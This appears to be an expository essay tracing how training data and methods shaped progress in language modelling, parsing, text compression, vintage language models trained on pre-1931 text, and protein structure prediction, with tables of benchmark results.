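Researchers later removed the treebank's brackets and tags and used the plain text to train *language models*, which predict each word from the words before it. The usual version, prepared by Tomáš Mikolov, has about 930,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. It is all in lower case, with one symbol replacing every number and another replacing every rare word.

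The measure is *perplexity*. If a model gives the $N$ words of a test text probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 has a perplexity of 10 on them, as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely words each time. Perplexity is based on multiplying probabilities, so ratios matter more than differences, and going from 40 to 20 is as big a step as going from 140 to 70.

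The older models counted how often each word followed the previous few. With 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs, and the training text contains fewer than a million, so most pairs never occur. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and much of what it learns about "Monday" also applies to "Tuesday". *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) lists most of the results below from 2014 to 2017. The older results are from Mikolov's comparisons, and the last two are from OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

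| Model | Year | Training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to five words in a row, smoothed | Method from the 1990s | Treebank | 141 |
| Mikolov's recurrent network | 2010 | Treebank | 125 |
| Small LSTM without dropout | 2014 | Treebank | 114.5 |
| Large LSTM with dropout | 2014 | Treebank | 78.4 |
| Recurrent highway network | 2016 | Treebank | 65.4 |
| Network designed by automated search | 2016 | Treebank | 62.4 |
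| LSTM tuned by Melis and colleagues | 2017 | Treebank | 58.3 |
| LSTM that keeps adapting as it reads the test text | 2018 | Treebank | 46.5 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | Web pages | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 20.5 |

Perplexity fell by a factor of 2.4 from the counting method to the tuned LSTM, with both trained on the same 930,000 words. Dropout made much of this improvement possible, since a large network without it would have memorized such a short text.

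In 2017 Melis and colleagues asked how much of the recent progress came from new network designs. They used an automatic tuner to choose settings for the LSTM and the two newer designs from 2016, including the step size and the amount of dropout in different parts of the network. At about 24 million weights, the newer designs scored 62.2 and 59.7, and the LSTM did best, at 58.3. Repeated runs varied by about 0.4, and the researchers regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM, a twenty-year-old design, had looked worse mainly because nobody had tuned it as carefully. Merity and colleagues independently found much the same, with an LSTM that scored 57.3.

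Tuning explains only part of the 20-point improvement over the 2014 LSTM of the same size. The 2017 networks also used one set of word vectors for both input and output, and a newer kind of dropout that switches off the same units at every word of a passage. Without the shared vectors the LSTM's perplexity was 63.2, and without the new dropout it was 64.5. The two effects add up to about 11 points, though this sum is crude because Melis and colleagues removed them one at a time. That leaves about 9 points for tuning and smaller design changes.

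The tuner needed about 1,500 training runs for one such network. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625. Melis and colleagues give this figure as nearly 8,000, apparently because they calculated 6⁵ instead of 5⁶. Knowing the right settings counts as an idea in the sense used here, but in this case researchers found them through computation. The treebank's small size helped, as TIMIT's had, and Melis and colleagues note that the same kind of search would take far more compute in machine translation, where the standard datasets are much larger.

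OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the treebank without training them on it, and argued that the text was safe to use because it is older than the modern web. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, was trained on about 8 million web pages and had a perplexity of 65.9, worse than the LSTM, which had a fifth of the weights and was trained only on the treebank. The treebank's odd format presumably explains part of this gap. The largest GPT-2 was trained on the same pages and reached 35.8, so the improvement over the smallest came from a bigger network and the compute to train it. Training on outside text beat the best results from training on the treebank only when the networks were much larger.

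### Parsers that learned from outside text

The hidden layers of a language model proved useful for parsing. ELMo (2018) runs language models over a sentence in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word in its context, which a parser can take as input. In *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018), Kitaev and Klein describe a parser that uses self-attention between the words of a sentence. It scored 93.55 when trained on the treebank alone, a record for a single parser without outside data, and 95.13 with ELMo.

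Scores from the treebank alone have risen little since. In *Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar Parsing on Penn Treebank* (2019), Zhou and Zhao tried 8, 12 and 16 attention layers in two versions of their parser. All six scores on development sentences were between 93.4 and 93.8, and the deepest networks did slightly worse than the shallowest. The NLP-progress list *Constituency parsing* gives 94.1 for a 2020 parser without a pretrained language model and 95.7 for the same parser with one. The top score on the list, also from 2020, is 96.4.

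These gains might have come from the size of the pretrained networks and not from the text. *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training* (2018) checks this by combining the same kind of parser with several versions of BERT, Google's pretrained network, and training each combination on the treebank.

| BERT's pretraining text | Weights (millions) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
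| No BERT | 26 | 93.6 |
| Chinese | 110 | 93.6 |
| 104 languages | 185 | 95.0 |
| English | 117 | 95.3 |
| English, larger network | 341 | 95.7 |

The network trained on Chinese text had four times as many weights as the parser without BERT but performed no better. The control is imperfect, because weights suited to Chinese may hinder English parsing as well as help it. But the result suggests that by 2018 the parser needed more English text, and that neither a larger network nor more computation would have made up for the shortage.

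Scores probably levelled off near 94 because the treebank's 40,000 sentences contain too few examples of how particular words behave. Raw text supplies these examples without any brackets. Errors in the treebank can't explain the plateau, since parsers with outside text reached 96.4 against the same answers. The newspaper sentences are also a narrow sample of English. The attention network of 2015 scored 92.1 on the *Wall Street Journal* but only 84.6 on text from the web.

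Scores for parsers trained only on the treebank rose from 84.1 for Magerman's parser to 93.55 for Kitaev and Klein's. This cut the error, measured as the shortfall from 100, by 59% over 23 years. Parsers that also used outside text then cut the remaining error by 44% in two years. The treebank's lag to best use was about 26 years for parsing, and by the end of that time data had become the limiting factor.

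The text that relieved this shortage was already available. The word vectors of 2015 were trained on 10 billion words and added 0.3 points. The standard version of ELMo was trained on less than a tenth as many words but added about 1.6 points to a much stronger parser. The older vectors represented a word with the same numbers wherever it appeared, while ELMo's numbers depended on the rest of the sentence.

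## Wikipedia and digitized books

ELMo, which raised parsing scores in 2018, was trained on a text collection that Google researchers had released in 2013. Other large collections of English text were much older. Project Gutenberg began putting books on computers in 1971, Wikipedia opened in 2001, and Google began scanning library books in about 2004. By 1990, the Association for Computational Linguistics already had hundreds of millions of words on computer tape, including 130 literary books, and had sent tapes to about 25 research groups and individuals. Neural networks first used such text to make large gains on many different language tasks in 2018, with OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT.

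### Counting words

By 2001 the web held hundreds of billions of words, but researchers still developed most language programs on a million words or fewer. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four standard methods on increasing amounts of news articles, scientific abstracts and other English text, up to a billion words. The methods had one small task, choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Adding text made more difference than the choice of method, raising accuracy from somewhat over 80% with a million words to around 95% with a billion, and accuracy was still rising at the end.

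A lack of data limited progress on this task, and Banko and Brill could get more because the labels required no human annotation. If a carefully edited text uses "than" in a sentence, "than" is almost certainly the right word, so the text itself supplies the label. Parsing did require annotation, because someone had to draw the trees.

Google took counting much further in 2006, when it released counts of word sequences, up to five words long, from a trillion words of web pages. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) announced an essay, written with Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig, that urged researchers to rely on such data instead of looking for elegant theories. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the three thought its size more than made up for this. They also wrote that it could serve as the basis of a complete model for some tasks, if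 only people knew how to extract that model. This is a large concession, because it means researchers had the data but lacked a method to make full use of it.

### Early neural networks on large collections

Researchers were slower to train neural networks on this much text, mainly because the networks needed so much computation for each word. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) describes an early attempt with Wikipedia. Ronan Collobert and colleagues used the November 2007 edition, which had about 631 million words after cleaning. They trained a network to score genuine 11-word windows of text higher than windows whose middle word had been swapped for a random one. Training took about four weeks, and another three after they added 221 million words of Reuters news.

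The group then reused the network's word vectors in networks for other tasks. For finding names of people, places and organizations, the F1 score rose from 81.5 without the extra text to 87.6 with Wikipedia and 88.7 with both Wikipedia and Reuters. The best conventional system scored 89.3. More text clearly helped, but the group could not process much more of it. They wrote that if computers had been ten times faster, they would probably have found uses for datasets ten times bigger.

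Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, got around this with a simpler network. It averages the vectors of the neighboring words and predicts the word in the middle, with no hidden layer in between. For $N$ neighboring words, $D$ numbers per word, $H$ hidden units and a vocabulary of $V$ words, the work for each training example is roughly

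$$Q_{\text{older}} = ND + NDH + H\log_2 V, \qquad Q_{\text{new}} = ND + D\log_2 V$$

The logarithm appears because both networks arrange the vocabulary as a tree and pick a word by making a series of two-way choices, about 20 for a million words. With 10 neighbors, 100 numbers per word, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words, the older design needs about 511,000 steps and the new one about 3,000.

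Mikolov and colleagues found a better design that needed less computation, so they could train on more data, including 1.6 billion words in less than a day. As far as they knew, nobody had successfully trained an earlier design on more than a few hundred million words. Their main collection was about 6 billion tokens from Google News. Later in 2013, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* reported vectors trained on over 30 billion words.

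Tests of the new vectors also show how easily researchers could have underrated large datasets. Mikolov and colleagues varied the amount of text and the length of the vectors, and tested the vectors with analogies such as "*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?"

| Numbers per word | Correct with 24 million words | Correct with 783 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| 600 | 24.0% | 50.4% |

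Increasing only the amount of text adds about 10 points and increasing only the vector length adds about 11, but increasing both adds 37. Most earlier networks used vectors of 50 to 100 numbers, so their designers would have seen only a small part of the benefit of more text.

Networks that give a probability to every possible next word still required a lot of computation. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) compared them with models based on word counts, using the same 0.8 billion words for both. ELMo later used the same collection. Each recurrent network in the table ran alongside a simpler model based on sequences of up to nine words.

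| Model | Processor-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to five words in a row, smoothed | 300 | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network, 256 hidden units | 1,440 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent network, 512 hidden units | 2,880 | 54.5 |
| Recurrent network, 1,024 hidden units | 5,760 | 51.3 |
| Weighted combination of several models | – | 43.8 |

The combined model's perplexity was 35% lower than the count-based model's, with no additional text. Each doubling of the hidden layer's size doubled the training time and lowered perplexity by about 6%, with no sign of leveling off. Researchers didn't have enough computing power to make full use of a billion words with these networks.

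### Predicting the next word or a missing word

Banko and Brill's free labels are available for any text if the task is simply to predict words. "The dog chased the cat" supplies four examples: "The" with the answer "dog", "The dog" with the answer "chased", and so on. Training on next-word prediction adjusts the weights $\Theta$ to make this sum as large as possible:

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1};\, \Theta)$$

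Here $u_i$ is the word (or piece of a word) at position $i$, and $k$ is the number of earlier ones the network uses to predict it. To predict well, the network has to learn some grammar and some facts, since both affect which word comes next.

Next-word prediction was an old task, but researchers did not know how best to use it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which introduced GPT-1, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues write that it was unclear which training task produced the most useful knowledge, and that there was no consensus on how to transfer that knowledge to other tasks. They trained a 12-layer transformer on next-word prediction, kept all its weights, added one output layer and briefly continued training on labeled examples. Earlier systems had often kept only the word vectors.

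GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tasks and scored 72.8 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 68.9 for the best earlier system. When Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM trained on the same books, the average score across their test tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. A transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. Using a transformer instead of an LSTM therefore added 5.6 points and pretraining added 14.8, though the second gain reflects both the books and the knowledge of how to use them.

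A few months later, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) replaced next-word prediction with *masked-word prediction*, so that the network could use the words on both sides of a gap. Ordinary prediction doesn't work when the network can use both sides, because information about each word would leak through the layers to the position where the network has to predict it. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, or 30 in a passage of 200, and the network predicts only those. The program replaces about 24 of the 30 with a blank symbol and 3 with random tokens, and leaves 3 unchanged, since the texts that the network processes later will have no blanks.

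The smaller version of BERT was about the size of GPT-1 and averaged 79.6 on GLUE, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1 on the same tasks. But it was also trained on more than three times as much text, so this comparison mixes data and method. To isolate the method, Devlin and colleagues trained the same network from left to right on BERT's text. On a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, this version got an F1 score of 77.8, while the version trained to predict masked words got 87.9, so the new way of using the text raised the score on that test by about ten points.

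### How much text the breakthroughs needed

Zhu, Kiros and colleagues built BookCorpus for a project that matched novels with their film versions, described in *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015). GPT-1 was later trained on BookCorpus, and BERT was trained on BookCorpus and the English Wikipedia. Neither model used an unusually large amount of text.

| Year | Use | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
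| 2001 | Banko and Brill's word choices | News, abstracts and other English | 1 billion |
| 2006 | Google's counts of word sequences | Web pages | 1 trillion |
| 2011 | Collobert's word vectors | Wikipedia and Reuters news | 0.85 billion |
| 2013 | First word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues | Google News | 6 billion |
| 2013 | One Billion Word benchmark | Text from a translation workshop | 0.8 billion |
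| 2015 | Zhu and colleagues' sentence network | BookCorpus | 0.98 billion |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | BookCorpus | 0.98 billion |
| 2018 | BERT | BookCorpus (0.8 billion) and Wikipedia (2.5 billion) | 3.3 billion |

GPT-1 was trained on about as many words as Banko and Brill used in 2001, and a sixth as many as were used for the word vectors of 2013. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a lack of data delayed it. The two figures for BookCorpus probably differ because the text was prepared differently, as *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) suggests.

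The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Radford and colleagues chose BookCorpus because it has long continuous passages. The One Billion Word benchmark was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a network can't learn from it how one paragraph leads to the next. Devlin and colleagues also considered whole documents essential.

Project Gutenberg passed 10,000 free e-books in 2003. At 89,000 words each, the average length of a BookCorpus file, they would total about 900 million words, although some of Gutenberg's texts are short or not in English. Wikipedia reached a similar size by about 2008. By this estimate, enough continuous text to train GPT-1 was available 10 to 15 years before its release, whether or not anyone then had the computers to train it.

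BERT may not have needed the books. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) describes a version trained only on Wikipedia that scored 84.3 on the largest GLUE task, compared with 84.4 for the original. It scored 3.4 and 3.6 points lower on two smaller tasks, but its training settings also differed, so the missing books may not explain the whole gap.

### A fixed sample of Wikipedia

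Wikipedia has grown every year, which makes it hard to tell whether better results come from better methods or from more text. One sample, however, has not changed since 2006. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* defines *enwik8* as the first 100 million bytes of the English Wikipedia download of 3 March 2006. Each character of plain English takes up one byte, though the file also contains formatting codes and some text in other languages. A larger file, *enwik9*, contains the first billion bytes.

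The test is to compress the file and then restore it exactly. Compression depends on prediction, because a program can store a character to which it gave probability $p$ in about

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. A character with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a character with a probability of 1/16 costs four. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued in 2006 that modeling text perfectly would be as hard as artificial intelligence itself. As a yardstick he gave Claude Shannon's estimate that written English has about one bit of information per character.

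Much of the record comes from Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, a contest that pays for improvements. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs without the contest's limits on time and memory. The last column includes the size of the decompression program, since part of the text could otherwise be stored there without being counted. The bits per character are calculated from the file sizes.

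| Date | Program | Method | Bits per character | With program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | gzip | Replaces repeated strings | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| March 2006 | paq8f | Mixes many predictions | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | The same, tuned to this text | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | The same | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | The same | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | The same | 1.22 | 1.22 |
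| October 2023 | NNCP | Transformer | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| By March 2026 | cmix v21 | Mixes many predictions, including an LSTM's | 1.17 | 1.19 |

The programs that mix predictions work one bit at a time. Each of many small models estimates the probability $p_i$ that the next bit is a 1, based for instance on the last few letters or the current word. The program combines the estimates as

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

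where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and adjusts the weights $w_i$ after every bit. If two models estimate 0.8 and 0.6 and have weights of 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.76. This is a very small neural network learning to predict what comes next. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the winners have relied on such prediction since 2006, long before it became fashionable.

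The prize record comes unusually close to measuring the effect of ideas alone. The text was fixed, and the rules listed in *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) forbid GPUs and limit memory. The starting program of 2006 and the winner of 2017 each needed about five hours, though the winner ran on a newer processor and used 1.05 gigabytes of memory, up from 0.85. Over those eleven years, the total size fell by 17%.

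Relaxing the limits on computing helped these programs only a little. According to Mahoney's ranking, cmix took seven times as long on enwik9 as a 2019 version of phda9 and used five times as much memory. Its compressed enwik8 was only 2.6% smaller.

Transformers gain more from extra text. Bellard's *NNCP* describes a program that trains a transformer, a general-purpose network, on a file while compressing it. On enwik8, NNCP does slightly worse than cmix, which people had refined by hand for years. On enwik9, which has ten times as much text, NNCP does better, needing 0.853 bits per character against 0.864 for cmix, excluding the size of the programs themselves.

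Researchers who study language models train on the first 90 million characters of enwik8, tune on the next 5 million and test on the last 5 million, according to *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). On a similar split, an LSTM by Alex Graves scored 1.67 bits per character in 2013, and Transformer-XL, a large transformer, scored 0.99 in 2019, a 41% reduction in six years with almost the same training text. A new design in *Breaking Quadratic Barriers* (2025) scored 1.04, about the same as the strong transformers in its comparison, so progress on this amount of text may have slowed.

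These scores look better than those of the compressors partly because the test is easier. A compressor starts with no data, and its early mistakes count toward its score, while a network has already been trained on 90 million characters. The network's score also leaves out its size, although Transformer-XL's 277 million weights would take up more space than the whole file, even at one byte each. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects that counting size excludes the large models in which modern AI improves. This is a fair criticism of the prize as a measure of AI, but excluding those models also makes the prize record useful here, because it separates ideas from computing power better than the language-model scores do.

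*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) shows how far computation can replace text as training data. It presents a model trained only on artificial data from a computer program, which was then tested on Wikipedia in six languages without further training. By the millionth byte, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits to encode each byte, depending on the language, compared with 8 at the start. Part of this range comes from the writing systems, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. *StateSMix* (2026) describes a small network that learns from scratch as it compresses, and that averaged 2.12 bits per byte over the first million bytes of enwik8. This average includes the early bytes, which take more bits to encode, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

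### Text that researchers could not use

As with the web, one can object that scattered text isn't a dataset until someone prepares and releases it. Cleaning can change a collection a lot. When Chelba and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from their text, it shrank from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion.

BookCorpus was badly prepared, but it still worked as training data for language models such as BERT. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in the original files were unique. Another 98 files were empty, and more than a quarter of the books were romances. The makers of BookCorpus had downloaded free self-published e-books of more than 20,000 words from one website, Smashwords. BERT's version of Wikipedia also took little preparation, since Devlin and colleagues mostly left out lists, tables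 and headers. A small team could have prepared either dataset years earlier, although Smashwords opened only in 2008.

Legal access was a more serious obstacle. Hundreds of the BookCorpus files carried notices against copying or sharing them, and the makers later stopped distributing the collection, so existing text can become unavailable again. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) reports that nobody outside the original team knows which version of Wikipedia BERT was trained on, so other researchers can only approximate its training data.

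The reply is strongest for Google's scans, which most researchers could not get at all before Harvard's 2025 release. Cargnelutti and colleagues report that the release contains 242 billion tokens, roughly 250 times the number of words in BookCorpus. If Google's 40 million books are about as long on average as those in the release, they contain around 10 trillion tokens.

Scanned books also need more cleaning than e-books. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the Harvard collection, with 217 billion tokens. The cleaning program rejoins words split by line breaks and removes page numbers, running headers and duplicate scans of pages. Two scans of a page rarely produce identical text, because the text-recognition software makes different mistakes each time. The program therefore reduces each page to a 128-bit string,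 with similar pages getting similar strings, and treats two pages as duplicates if their strings differ by at most 6 bits. It does not correct individual recognition mistakes.

Most of this work took little computing time. The search for duplicate pages took 164 hours of processor time for the whole collection, or about 0.6 seconds per book. But scoring every paragraph with a small language model took months of GPU time, though users don't need those scores to train on the text. Standard web-cleaning programs don't suit a library well, since many of them keep only English and would discard half of the collection.

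Limited access, much more than the need for cleaning, explains why researchers outside Google waited so long for these books. It doesn't explain the timing of GPT-1 and BERT, which didn't use them. BERT was developed at Google, which had been scanning books for well over a decade, but it was trained only on Wikipedia and a few thousand amateur novels. Copyright may have discouraged Google's researchers from using the scans, but BERT still set records on eleven tasks without them.

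Researchers first used Harvard's books in a language model less than a year after the books' public release, though the first scans were made earlier. The training text for K2-V2, an open reasoning model, included them as a source of long documents before the end of 2025. Two groups have since used them to build language models trained only on old texts.

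## Modern methods tried on old or limited data

Researchers have trained new language models on old books and tried similar experiments with other kinds of data. They apply today's methods to an old dataset or a reduced version of a large one, or they give an old method more data. In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did both with a network from 1989.

### The 1989 digit network

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built a small convolutional network to read digits from handwritten zip codes, five years before MNIST existed. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a teaching exercise based on Karpathy's experiment, describes it as possibly the first practical use of a network trained entirely by backpropagation. In earlier networks, people had set some of the weights by hand. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and its input was a grey image of 16 by 16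 pixels. LeCun's group trained it for three days on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through 7,291 images. It misread 102 of 2,007 test images.

Karpathy's laptop ran the same training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, and his version made 82 errors. He could not match the original exactly. He believes the 1989 images are lost, so he drew the same number of digits from MNIST and shrank them. He also had to guess some settings, because the 1989 paper doesn't explain the wiring between the first two hidden layers, and symbols seem to be missing from the formula for the starting weights in the surviving file. The limit on the size of these weights could be 2.4 divided by either the number of inputs to a unit or the square root of that number. For a unit with 25 inputs, the limit would be 0.096 or 0.48. Karpathy assumed the square root.

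He then added modern methods one after another, keeping each change as he went on to the next.

| Change | Passes through the data | Errors on 7,291 training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 design) | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Different formula for the error, designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight | 23 | 0 | 72 |
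| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU units | 80 | 106 | 32 |

The new error formula let the network memorize its training images perfectly but didn't improve its test results. AdamW removed 15 test errors, perhaps partly because its default settings also keep the weights small, which discourages memorizing. The shifted images removed the most errors, 29. Dropout probably accounts for the removal of most of the last 11, since ReLU units made little difference when Karpathy tried them in the original network. Making more passes over the training images didn't help much on its own.

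The most useful change was making extra training images from the old ones. It counts as an improvement in method, and Bell Labs was using a version of it by 1995, but it worked because 7,291 images were too few for the network.

Karpathy estimates that the final version took almost four times as long to train as the original, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989 instead of 3. It took no longer to read a digit. A few other modern ideas gave no further gains, and a tiny transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would eventually have required a bigger computer.

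### Better methods or seven times the data

Karpathy also trained the network on 50,000 MNIST images, about seven times as many, with the old methods and with the new ones.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

Modern methods alone cut the errors by 61%, more data alone cut them by 34%, and the two together cut them by 71%. If the gains were independent, each would remove the same share of errors with or without the other, and the expected number of errors with both would be

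$$82 \times \frac{32}{82} \times \frac{54}{82} \approx 21$$

The actual number was 24, which would make methods and data weak substitutes. That is plausible because shifted images partly substitute for new ones, but a difference of three errors could easily be chance. By the paired test that Yadav and Bottou used for MNIST, even the drop from 32 to 24 is significant only if the two networks differ on at most 22 images. The drops from 82 to 32 and from 82 to 54 would be significant even if the networks had no errors in common.

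On these numbers, better methods would have helped more in 1989 than seven times the data. But this compares 33 years of ideas with a fairly modest increase in data, and a larger increase might have done more. The run with more data and the old methods also needed about 30 times as much training as the original. It made 100 passes through 50,000 images, which would have taken the Sun workstation about 90 days.

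The gains would probably have been smaller on the original images than on the MNIST substitutes. The original test set included about 40 mangled digits, while people can read nearly all of MNIST's. If all 40 were among the original 102 errors and no method could read them, only the other 62 errors were avoidable. Cutting those by 61% would have left about 64 errors in total, a reduction of 37%. Adding more data would have run into the same limit, so modern methods would probably still have reduced errors more than extra data did.

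### Language models trained only on old text

Language models allow a similar test with much more data. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the name "vintage" to models that learn only from text written before a chosen date. His talk *Vintage Large Language Models* describes the difficulties of finding enough old text and keeping newer text out.

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models on historical text. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and compares it with other historical models and two modern ones. The training text for *GPT-1905* ends just before Einstein's first papers on relativity, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar project for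 classical Chinese.

The scores below come from Luo and colleagues. One test consists of grade-school science questions, and the other involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Both are multiple choice, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Training text (billions of tokens) | Weights (billions) | Science questions | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
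| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | – | 1.22 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | – | 0.34 | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | – | 3.29 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 40 | 3.29 | – | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 | 4 | – | – |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 | 13 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | – | 1.55 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
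| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | – | 4 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

On everyday scenes, talkie needed eight times as many weights as GPT-2 to get about the same score. But the models differ in size, amount of training text and training time, so the table can't show how much the age of the text matters.

Levine and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison by training a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, with the same network design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average. The two were similar on basic language understanding and working with numbers, and the gap was larger on factual knowledge. When the researchers dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

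The wording of a test also matters. Luo and colleagues took everyday scenes that don't depend on modern life and had a current model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose, so "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 48.2% | 41.2% |
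| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Talkie was 15 points behind Qwen3-4B in modern wording and less than 2 points behind in the old wording. Each model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the two are nearly equal. Talkie's 52.3% in the old wording is still 14 points below Qwen's 66.2% in modern wording, though that comparison is also imperfect because the rewritten questions may be harder or easier than the originals.

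Vintage models show surprisingly little knowledge of their own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tested models on questions about the past. When the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, talkie's basic version did best in every category, as its training would suggest. When models had to write out the answers, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6 on knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Gemini benefits from far more than old text, including what people have since written about the period, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

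For some skills, such as writing Python programs, the right data did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few short programs as examples and asked them to write new ones. The models improved slowly with more computation, but they stayed far behind models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The vintage models' correct answers were all single lines or small edits of an example. In one of the better answers, talkie turned a program for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

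### How long enough text had existed

The language model talkie was trained on text published by the end of 1930, apart from some later text that slipped through the filters. Enough text for a capable language model had therefore existed on paper for almost a century. But computers could not process it until people had scanned the pages and converted the images to text, and most researchers could not get the converted text until much later.

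TypewriterLM is the clearest example. Harvard's book collection, which became public in 2025, supplied 97.7% of the model's training text. The gap between the data and the model was 113 years counted from the model's cutoff date, 20 years from the first scans at Harvard in 2006, and one year from the public release. The last figure is the right one for researchers outside Google, and it fits the "datasets come first" view well.

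The amount of usable old text depended on progress in machine learning as well as on scanning, because the quality of the transcription makes a large difference. Levine and colleagues trained models on several versions of the same old texts. Training on the output of ordinary text-recognition software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better software now exists, but it uses modern language models, which sometimes insert modern facts into old books.

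Vintage models are better evidence about what kind of text language models need. Talkie learned to handle ordinary English about as well as its twin did, without training on any web pages. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, and think this would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If they're right, the web mattered mostly because it was large and already digital. But it was both by 2006, when Google counted word sequences in a trillion words of web pages, so the vintage models don't change when enough text became available.

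### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but working out one protein's shape in the laboratory takes months or years. They have deposited these shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on that archive, became the first program to predict most shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods.

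*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 placed the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program. All the teams could use the public protein structures, and several used the same large collection of protein sequences as DeepMind's team, so differences in data probably don't explain the gap.

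The archive opened with only a handful of structures, so counting from 1971 greatly overstates how long it had been large enough for AlphaFold 2. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested how many structures the method needs. They rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form others could train, matched its accuracy and then retrained it on parts of the data. They could use short runs for these tests because, in the full run, the network had reached about 90% of its final accuracy after only 3% of the training time.

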